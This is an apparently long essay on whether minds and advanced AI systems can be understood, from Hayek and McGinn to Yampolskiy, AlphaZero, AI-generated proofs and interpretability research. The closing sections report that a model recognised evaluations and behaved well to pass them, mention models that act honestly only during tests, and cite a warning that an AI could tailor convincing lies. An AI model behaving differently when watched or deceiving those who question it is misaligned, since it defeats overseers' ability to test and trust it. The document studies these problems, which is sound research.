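Hayek's argument sets too high a standard for explanation. A device that can tell every possible sorting machine apart must be enormous, but explaining one machine requires a model of only that machine. For example, the six-word rule "Accept it if it is red" gives a machine's decision for all 1,024 kinds of object. Most possible machines have no rule this short, since there are far more machines than short rules. So whether a brain can contain a good account of itself depends on how regular brains are, which we can't find out by counting.

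One of Hayek's own examples shows how much a short description can do. He imagined a calculating machine that can display numbers up to 999,999,999, and argued that nobody could use it to work out how many different calculations it can perform. Counting zero, there are 500,000,000 ways to add two different numbers and get 999,999,999, and 499,999,999 ways to get 999,999,998. These two totals alone account for as many additions as the machine can display. But a little algebra gives the number of all such additions, which is

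500,000,000² = 250,000,000,000,000,000.

The number has 18 digits, so the machine could display it in two halves if its owner wrote down the first half. She still hasn't counted the machine's other operations, but a formula and a sheet of paper have let her work with a number much too long for its display.

A narrower version of Hayek's claim is correct. No brain can keep, in one part of itself, an exact record of whatever state the whole is in. Suppose a brain had ten switches and used eight of them to model the whole brain. The model could be in 2⁸ = 256 states and the brain in 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so each state of the model would have to stand for four states of the brain on average.

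Hayek also thought that a complete account of how our minds represent the world would lead to an infinite regress, because it would have to include a representation of that representation, and so on. But a description can include itself without a regress. Take this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

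Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own text. The trick works because half of the text repeats the other half, so a short part is enough to produce the whole.

### Notes, machines and other people

Hayek's limit applies only to what we can explain "by means of the same brain". He thought it logically possible that people who understood the principle of the brain could build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* conflicts with this passage when it attributes to him the view that no "man or machine" can ever predict the mind. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have since argued that nobody can perfectly model the human brain and mind. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*,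 replies that they show only that such modelling is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

A hundred neuroscientists with notebooks and computers can tell far more things apart than one brain can. By Hayek's principle, they might therefore be able to explain one member's brain in detail, though not the whole group and its equipment.

In *Hayek's Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, Feser connects the 1952 argument with a later one about tacit rules, which people follow without being able to state them, as native speakers do with grammar. Hayek argued that a speaker who states one of her rules relies on other rules that she hasn't stated. He added that this doesn't make any particular rule impossible to state. Just as there is always a larger number but no number larger than all the others, there may always be an unstated rule without there being one that nobody could ever state.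 A linguist can therefore keep adding to the grammar of her own language, and a colleague can write down the rules she uses while she does it.

Hayek's argument therefore casts doubt on whether a person can completely understand her own brain, at least in the strict form, or predict in detail what it will do without help. It does not rule out predictions made with machines or by other people, or functional understanding, which needs only the kind of explanation Hayek thought we could have.

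### A forecast about yourself

In 1960 the British neuroscientist Donald MacKay described a limit on self-knowledge that would apply even to a very simple brain. Suppose the state of a woman's brain determines everything she does, and a scientist who has measured it correctly predicts that she will order tea this afternoon, without telling her. If he had shown her the prediction at lunchtime and she had believed it, that new belief would have changed the state of her brain from the one he measured, so the prediction might have been wrong.

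The scientist can try to allow for the effect of telling her his prediction. If she likes to prove people wrong, he can't succeed, because she will order coffee if he predicts tea, and vice versa. If she is easily influenced, either prediction will come true as long as she believes it. MacKay pointed out that even then she wouldn't have to believe it. If she rejected it, she might order something else, and she would have been right to reject it. So before she chooses, she can doubt any prediction without being mistaken.

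A probability gives the scientist more room. Say that when he announces a probability q that she will order tea, and she believes him, the real probability becomes 0.9 − 0.8q. An announcement of 80 per cent would make the real figure 26 per cent. But an announcement of 50 per cent would be correct, because

0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Simon used this idea in 1954 to show that a published election forecast can be accurate even if it changes how people vote. At least one probability will always stay accurate after it is announced, provided the real figure changes with the announced one without sudden jumps. MacKay's point still holds for a definite prediction of a single choice.

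This argument limits predictive understanding only when a person tries to predict her own choices before she makes them. It doesn't apply to Centaur, which predicted the choices of people who never saw its predictions. The argument also rules out one form of complete understanding, because a person can't take in a full description of her present brain without changing that brain. She could still study a full description of her brain as it was yesterday.

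### Charlesworth's theorem

A similar obstacle arises when someone tries to prove things about a perfect copy of herself. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) introduces it with a game for two players, who can be people or programs. Both receive the text of a program and try to work out whether it will ever stop. They have no time limit and may make mistakes or give no answer. A player wins by being right when the other is wrong, or by proving the right answer and also proving that the other player will never give it.

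Suppose Alice plays against a program called S, and knows S extremely well. For every program that S might receive, she can prove whether S will give a wrong answer and, if S does answer, what the answer will be. Now both receive a program called CheckMate. Like the program D in the proof of the halting problem, CheckMate uses S to test whether CheckMate itself will stop, and then does the opposite of what S answers.

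If S gives an answer, that answer is wrong, and Alice can prove this and give the other answer. If S never answers, CheckMate waits forever. Alice can prove that S won't give a wrong answer, conclude that it won't answer at all, and correctly reply that CheckMate runs forever.

But if S were a perfect simulation of Alice, it would play exactly as well as she does. So she can't know a perfect simulation of herself this well.

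Charlesworth warns that this informal version isn't a proof, because it relies on people reasoning about their own reasoning, which easily leads to paradox. The theorem itself replaces Alice with any function from whole numbers to whole numbers, and her proofs with formal proofs in a system that extends Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. It therefore doesn't require people to be infallible or to work like computers. Bringing in colleagues wouldn't help Alice either, because the informal version treats all of humanity as one player.

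This is an advantage over the more familiar appeal to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but people aren't consistent formal systems. Charlesworth cites Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the idea that we can't understand our own minds is only a metaphorical analogue of Gödel's result.

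Charlesworth needs a further assumption to apply his theorem to self-understanding. He names it after the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that a person doesn't really understand something until she has taught it to a computer. Charlesworth's version is that fully understanding any physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He takes no position on whether this is true, and limits his conclusion to a "rigorous and deductive interpretation" of the ancient command to know thyself.

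That interpretation is very demanding, because Alice would need to be able to prove things about S's answers to infinitely many programs. If we accept the assumption, the theorem rules out complete self-understanding in this sense. It doesn't prevent Alice from running a simulation of herself and finding its predictions reliable, or from having a good functional understanding of how her memory works and how to improve it.

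### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

Hayek, MacKay and Charlesworth all rely on the fact that a mind is studying itself. The linguist Noam Chomsky started instead from the fact that humans are animals. In the 1970s he distinguished problems, which we can investigate with concepts we more or less have, from mysteries, which may be beyond human abilities.

Chomsky argues that whatever gives an animal its abilities also limits them. A child can learn a language quickly because her brain is prepared for languages of a certain kind, and the same preparation would make a very different kind of language hard to learn. Rats are good at mazes, but they seem unable to learn one where they have to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, however much they are trained. He thinks that our ability to do science probably has limits too. One of his candidates for a mystery is how people choose what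 to say, as opposed to the grammar they use to say it.

The human mind almost certainly has limits, but this doesn't tell us where they are. Scientists can also make use of things that remain mysterious to them. Chomsky points out that Newton found it absurd that gravity could act across empty space, and that physicists eventually stopped expecting the world to be intuitive and settled for theories they could understand. They can still use Newton's theory to predict what would happen to a planet if the sun lost half its mass.

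In 1989, Colin McGinn argued that humans are "cognitively closed" to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness, meaning that our ways of forming concepts can never give us a grasp of it. Rats are closed in this sense to some properties that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to some that we can grasp. McGinn believes that the property behind consciousness exists and is not supernatural. But we learn about our experiences through introspection and about the brain through observation, and neither method reveals both. He thought that inference couldn't connect the two either, because theories based on observations of the brain would only introduce more physical concepts.

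That last step is the least convincing. Physicists introduced electric fields and curved space though nobody had perceived them, and these concepts explained the measurements. McGinn can reply that these are still concepts of things in space and that consciousness is different, but then his conclusion depends heavily on a guess about which concepts people will never invent.

Even if he is right, his argument applies only to complete understanding, and only to the part that connects the brain to experience. Anaesthetists can reliably predict how much of a drug will make a patient unconscious, and they know how to use it safely, although nobody has explained how the brain produces consciousness.

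### A missing concept or a missing answer

Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn's monkeys are a poor comparison. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it isn't puzzled, because it can't understand the question either. We are puzzled by consciousness, so we seem to have got further than the monkey. Dennett also noted that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. One of the possible books of short English sentences must contain the best explanation of consciousness that fits into 500 pages, and he saw no reason why we couldn't read it.

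A person can read every sentence of a mathematics textbook without understanding the book. But Dennett's objection does expose an important difference between lacking a concept and lacking an answer. A rat that can't learn the prime-number maze seems to lack the concept it needs, whereas a mathematician who can't prove Goldbach's conjecture understands the question and knows what a proof would look like. McGinn's claim is about missing concepts, and decades without an answer are poor evidence for it, because we would expect the same from a problem that is merely difficult.

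The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and argues that it makes no sense to suppose we could understand a problem but be unable to understand what would count as a solution. This seems too strong if it means that anyone who understands a question already has the concepts needed to follow the answer. A schoolchild can understand Fermat's last theorem, which he stated in 1637: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Charlesworth notes that the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995 uses algebraic geometry, a framework quite different from the original question's. Fermat didn't have the concepts to follow that proof, but he wasn't closed to them in McGinn's sense, since people with brains like his later invented and taught them.

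Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry make a related distinction between being unable to represent a true theory at all and being unable to find it satisfying. They argue that McGinn wants to establish the first but that his reasons support only the second. Quantum mechanics may be a theory that we can represent and use but never find intuitive. If an explanation of consciousness were like that, people might keep calling consciousness a mystery long after researchers could answer what-if questions about it.

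### Understanding from within

Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* is about what an experience is like for the one having it, which none of these explanations would capture. Bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. A biologist can measure the calls, trace the signals through the bat's brain and predict which way it will turn to catch a moth. Nagel argued that the biologist still wouldn't know what this is like for the bat, because an experience exists only from a particular point of view, and objective science gets its results by moving away from any particular point of view.

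She lacks what we can call "understanding from within". It is best treated as a fourth kind of understanding, because having it doesn't require having the other three, or vice versa. The bat presumably has it, but can't explain or predict anything about echolocation. An engineer who designs sonar for submarines has functional and predictive understanding of echolocation, but has never experienced it.

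If what it is like to be a bat is a fact about bats, then complete understanding of bats has to include it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is such a fact. David Lewis, replying to a similar argument about colour, argued that a person who sees red for the first time gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising the colour, rather than learning a new fact. Whoever is right, we might never understand bats in Nagel's sense, even if biologists could answer every what-if question about bat behaviour.

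Hayek thought we would always need understanding from within to deal with other people, since we can't replace our descriptions of thoughts and feelings with physical ones. We use our own experience to understand what others do and, to some extent, to predict it. For example, we know that a remark will hurt a friend because it would have hurt us. But Hayek put the limit in a different place from McGinn. On Feser's interpretation, Hayek's theory explains why experiences have the qualities they do, because it identifies these qualities with the ways the brain classifies things, but we can never fully explain how our thoughts come to have meaning or how we reason, since both depend on tacit rules.

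Introspection is also a poor guide to how the mind works. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

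## Are advanced AI systems beyond human comprehension?

Most people can't explain how they recognise a face. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks all sufficiently complex intelligences share this limitation. He argues that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people could not understand some of the explanations it gave.

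### Three impossibility claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defined two of the limits he has in mind, and he defined another in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019):

- Unexplainability is the impossibility of giving an explanation of certain decisions that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible".
- Incomprehensibility is the impossibility, for any human, of "completely understanding" a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.
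- Unpredictability is our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals.

The unexplainability and incomprehensibility claims are about complete understanding, since they use the phrases "100% accurate" and "completely." An explanation falls short if it omits even one factor that contributed slightly to the decision. The claims also cover only "certain" decisions, so a single inexplicable decision would make them true. Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully understand a program that plays tic-tac-toe. His main concern is superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, acting in new and unrestricted situations.

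Defined this way, the claims may well be true. But Yampolskiy ends with a much stronger claim, that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples counts against it. He writes that a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation would be accurate and a strong player could follow it, though it explains only why the move was good, not how the program came to choose it.

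### Is a trained network like a random string?

In his main argument, Yampolskiy compares explaining a neural network's decision to lossless compression. If a network bases a decision on billions of weights, listing them all only gives us another copy of the network, and a simpler explanation is less accurate. A useful explanation would have to be shorter than the network and still contain everything relevant to the decision. Mathematicians have proved that no method of lossless compression can shorten every string of digits.

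The proof works by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. A description that is at least ten digits shorter has at most n − 10 digits, and the number of such descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

Each description can stand for only one string, so the share of strings that we can shorten by ten or more digits is less than

2ⁿ⁻⁹ / 2ⁿ = 1/512.

For strings of 20 digits, there are only 2,047 short descriptions for 1,048,576 strings.

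This is correct, but it is a fact about all possible strings, nearly all of which look random. The strings people care about, such as the tenant's boiler log, are often easy to shorten. The argument therefore applies to a trained network only if its weights resemble a random string.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Someone with the training program, the rules of chess and the random numbers used at the start could regenerate every weight exactly, as long as the computers carried out every step in the same order. Together, these would be a lossless description far shorter than the weights. Yet nobody could use that description to see why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. Since the weights are highly compressible, incompressibility can't be the reason they are hard to understand.

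For a language model, the recipe also has to include the training text, which can make it longer than the weights. But engineers routinely round the weights from 16 binary digits to four with little loss of performance, so much of the detail hardly matters.

People can also recognise some of what a trained network has learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks have compact explanations. Their doubt is a better argument than the counting proof because it depends on what networks learn.

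Another problem with Yampolskiy's comparison is that he wants an explanation to keep only the information relevant to one decision. That is lossy compression, which the counting proof doesn't restrict.

### Finite memory

Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and that other minds could have far more. If so, a person can't have a separate mental state for every state of such a mind. He adds that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion.

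The same reasoning would make an ordinary laptop incomprehensible. Eight gigabytes of memory contain 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, binary digits. The number of possible states is 2 raised to that power, which has more than 20 billion digits. Reading the memory's contents aloud once, at one digit per second, would take about 2,180 years.

Nobody can keep track of all the states a laptop's memory can be in, but engineers understand that memory very well. Each cell keeps the last digit a program stored in it until a program stores another or the power goes off, and this rule covers every state. It is therefore a mistake to assume that understanding a system requires keeping track of all its states, and Hayek's argument about the brain contains a similar mistake.

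Yampolskiy could reply that a laptop's memory is regular and a superintelligence might not be. He may be right, but then the superintelligence would be hard to understand because of its irregularity, not its number of states.

Yampolskiy also compares people to simple machines that can't solve problems more powerful machines can. For example, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth, because it eventually runs out of memory to count the open ones. But he concedes that a superintelligence would have finite memory too, and that people could in theory do the same computations with unlimited time. So the difference is one of degree, and a person with a notebook can already keep track of far more than someone who can only remember seven items.

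### The intelligence gap

Another of Yampolskiy's arguments begins with the fact that some ideas are harder than others. Applicants for graduate study in mathematics average 163 on the quantitative part of a standard American exam, compared with 148 for applicants in history. Parents have to simplify a great deal when they explain to a five-year-old where babies come from. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be larger than these. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since no one has ever scored that high.

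The comparison with children is reasonable, and some explanations may be too hard for any adult, but the IQ figure of 250 doesn't support that claim. An IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people, not an amount of ability that a concept could require. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 would occur about once in 10²³ people. What people can understand also depends on the concepts that others have already invented and taught, as with the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

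His proof of unpredictability relies on the same gap, and on the same reasoning as the example of the chess player who couldn't predict a much stronger program's moves. He argues that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this shows that nobody can predict every decision. A beginner can predict a world champion's next move if there is only one legal move. The proof also doesn't apply to someone who runs a copy of the system and observes what it does, because she doesn't have to work out the decisions herself.

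Yampolskiy concedes that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained automata as an example of what we can predict. He himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue certain intermediate goals. He also quotes an example from Arbital, a website about AI alignment, in which someone who finds an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables are there to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. That person would have a small amount of functional understanding of a machine built by minds far beyond ours.

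### Decisions and unprovable truths

Yampolskiy's last argument is an analogy with Gödel's theorem. He compares an AI's decisions to mathematical conjectures, and explanations of those decisions to proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he infers that some decisions have no explanation.

We could match a thermostat's decisions with conjectures in the same way and still easily explain why the boiler came on. Yampolskiy admits that the matching may not preserve what the decisions are about. Without that link, we can't infer anything about a decision from a missing proof. One kind of proof also always exists, because a complete record of the computation, however long, proves that the system makes that decision when given that input. There may be no proof that the decision was the best one, but that is a separate question.

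### The refused loan

Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve her loan. A list of all 100 facts and the network's weights would be little use to her. Naming the two most important facts would be clearer, but Yampolskiy considers it inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, and the decision could have been different without them.

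Whether a short explanation is inaccurate depends on the question it answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network adds up points and approves anyone whose total is zero or more. The applicant gets −12 points for her income and −13 for her debts, and the other 98 facts can add at most 20 points for any applicant. Her total can't be higher than −5, so the network would refuse anyone with her income and debts. "Your income is too low for your debts" is then a short and fully accurate explanation of the refusal, even though it leaves out 98 facts.

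If the other facts could add up to 40 points, this explanation would be wrong, because the network might approve someone else with the same income and debts. But the lender could still answer a narrower question, such as what the applicant could change. Say her total is −5 and owing £4,000 less would add 6 points. The lender can run the network again with the lower debt and correctly tell her that it would approve the loan if she owed £4,000 less and nothing else changed. The other 98 facts still affect her total, but the answer doesn't need to mention them because they stay the same.

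Neither answer would help a regulator who wanted to know whether the network discriminates against women. Real networks also don't simply add up points, so it might take a lot of computation to show that the other 98 facts could never reverse a decision.

### Understanding and almost understanding

Yampolskiy anticipates the reply that partial explanations are good enough. "There is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it," he writes.

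This point is strong when the part we don't understand could contain what we are looking for. Suppose an explanation of the loan network correctly predicts 99.9 per cent of a million decisions and gets the other 1,000 wrong. The lender may not care if those are all borderline cases, but if they all involve a combination of answers that fraudsters can discover and reuse, the explanation has missed what the lender most needed to know. The 2023 account of the network that adds numbers also matched its scores very closely, but was wrong about how the network combined the numbers.

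The point is even stronger when the AI chooses what to leave out. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor a convincing lie to the abilities and weaknesses of the person who asked for an explanation. The point is much weaker when people choose the question and can check the answer independently, as the lender can by running the network again.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

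Chess can test whether a large gap in ability makes explanation impossible, because the program AlphaZero is far stronger than the best human players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero, including Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became world champion.

AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, so the researchers had to look for its ideas in its internal activity. They compared lines of play that it preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. For each idea, they searched for a list of numbers v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

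v · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, step t)

at every step t. Here z is the network's activity, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In other words, the preferred line had to contain at least as much of the idea at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers kept only ideas that another AI could learn from examples and that were easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human games. These ideas don't have names. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe one as roughly about moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

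Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
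| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why the advanced pawn was a weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that idea before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

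The players didn't learn another idea, which involved giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but not in a new puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

The study is small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Nobody took the second test without being taught first, so we can't rule out that the new puzzles were easier. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues write more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement. Because they selected ideas that another AI could learn, the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are too hard for people.

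Even so, the grandmaster's comments about the pawn are good evidence that a player can grasp at least one of AlphaZero's ideas after missing it at first. Yampolskiy could reply that chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, and that he is concerned with systems that act in the wider world. That is fair, but his conclusion then depends on what those systems will be like, not just on the gap in ability.

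### Who has to understand it?

Yampolskiy's definition of incomprehensibility is about what a single human can understand. Since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, mathematicians and philosophers have debated whether a proof must meet a similar standard. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

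If the four-colour theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Appel and Haken showed that such a map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer checked that a four-colouring of a smaller map can be turned into one of any map containing the arrangement, so that map can't be the smallest that needs five colours. The check took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no one could realistically repeat it by hand.

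The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians can survey a traditional proof and see for themselves that it is right, but had to accept the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem partly on the evidence of a kind of experiment. Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how we check it, not what makes it a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof-checking program had verified the whole argument. This settled most remaining doubts about the theorem's truth but didn't make it any clearer why four colours are enough. A mathematician can understand the plan of the proof without following all the cases.

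Scientists rely on this kind of trust all the time. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge. A student can know a theorem is true because an expert told her, but that doesn't tell her which step of the proof would fail if an assumption were dropped. A group can still understand a long proof collectively if each member understands one part and they know how the parts fit together.

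The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, shows how well this can work. The proof is tens of thousands of pages long, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 a startup, Axiom Math, announced that it had translated the proof into a form that a computer can check. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. So mathematicians had been right to trust the theorem.

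### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have such a proof, while Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results do.

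OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error in one of them also affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he is worried about the ones without a Lean proof, which are more than half.

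Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the manuscripts he looked at, which he thought cited other mathematicians' work better.

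Some of the results are already useful. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has removed some technical complications from the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. He had a functional understanding of the theorem, but he was relying on a proof that nobody had yet checked.

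### Checking a proof and grasping why it works

Even a machine-checked proof has to match the paper people read to understand it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. But someone who studied the paper to learn why the Lean proof works would be studying a different argument.

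A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows the widest gap so far between checking and understanding. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 and said he had found it with the company's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the version written in the Lean language as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. He ran four checks, including one with a second, independently written checker, and found no errors. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, also certified the proof.

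People can trust these checks without reading all 17 million lines. They need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and that the checking programs work, which a small group can do in a day or two. But in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician expects it to take a while before human mathematicians are convinced of the proof. Tymoczko similarly wanted mathematicians to be able to survey a proof for themselves.

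Understanding has progressed far more slowly. Alpöge said that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered a large area of the mathematics around it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. The column also cites William Thurston's 1994 view that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they produce a quota of theorems.

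A mathematician could use the Lean files to answer some what-if questions without understanding the proof. She could delete an assumption, run the checker again and see which files fail, much as Jonas and Kording did with their chip's transistors. But she would need to know the proof's main ideas to predict whether it would still work after a change, or whether the same idea would work for another problem.

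This proof is a fully accurate explanation that nobody completely understands, so Yampolskiy could cite it as an example. But his definition requires that it be impossible for any human to understand it completely, and a few days of trying can't show that. The proof also gives little support to the idea that an AI's reasoning must be too alien for us to understand. The checker accepts it only because every step follows from earlier ones by simple rules, and a patient person could follow any one of those steps. People lack an account of how the millions of steps fit together.

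Rubinstein has begun to write one for the original Riemann hypothesis, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, dated two days after the announcement, is 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to a main inequality and some results that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't yet fully prove any of them.

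## How much understanding does relying on an AI system require?

People can rely on a machine-checked theorem without understanding its proof, because the checker verifies every step. Nobody has a comparable check for a large language model, yet millions of people already rely on these models. Some interpretability researchers want to get as close as they can to complete understanding, while others would settle for functional understanding of the behaviours that matter most for safety.

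### Aiming to understand everything

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse circuits, argues for full understanding. It starts from the problem that two very different models can behave alike. For example, an honest model and one that only acts honestly during tests may answer every test question the same way.

The essay compares testing from the outside to the common practice of finding software faults by adding lines that print the values of a few variables. Each printout gives the programmer a little information, and she may piece together a misleading picture. If she uses a debugger, which pauses the program and lets her inspect its variables, she may suddenly find that many of her assumptions were wrong.

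The comparison is a little generous to interpretability. A debugger helps because a programmer chose and named the variables, whereas the hard part of interpreting a neural network is working out what the variables are. Jonas and Kording could inspect every transistor in their chip at every moment and still didn't find the adder.

The essay also argues that understanding carries over to new systems better than fixes that work for unknown reasons. For example, someone who changes a program's settings until a fault disappears doesn't know when it will return. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to see which changes to a model would break it. This matters because the most dangerous AI systems will probably be quite different from the ones researchers can study now.

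The essay acknowledges that full understanding has no watertight definition and may be impossible. It proposes measuring progress with increasingly strict tests. In one, researchers write an explanation of when part of a network becomes active, replace the real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the network performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones for now. The next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from which researchers might learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

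### Settling for what helps

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to have the same ambition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team explains that it was disappointed with progress and now works directly on safety problems. It tries the simplest methods first and measures success with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones.

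Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted this pattern (a "steering vector") from its activity while it took the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers knew very little about how the model recognised a test, but they could interfere with that ability enough to get a more realistic result.

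The 8 per cent figure should be interpreted cautiously, because subtracting a pattern from a network's activity can also damage the network in other ways. The DeepMind team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One useful check is to subtract a random pattern of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

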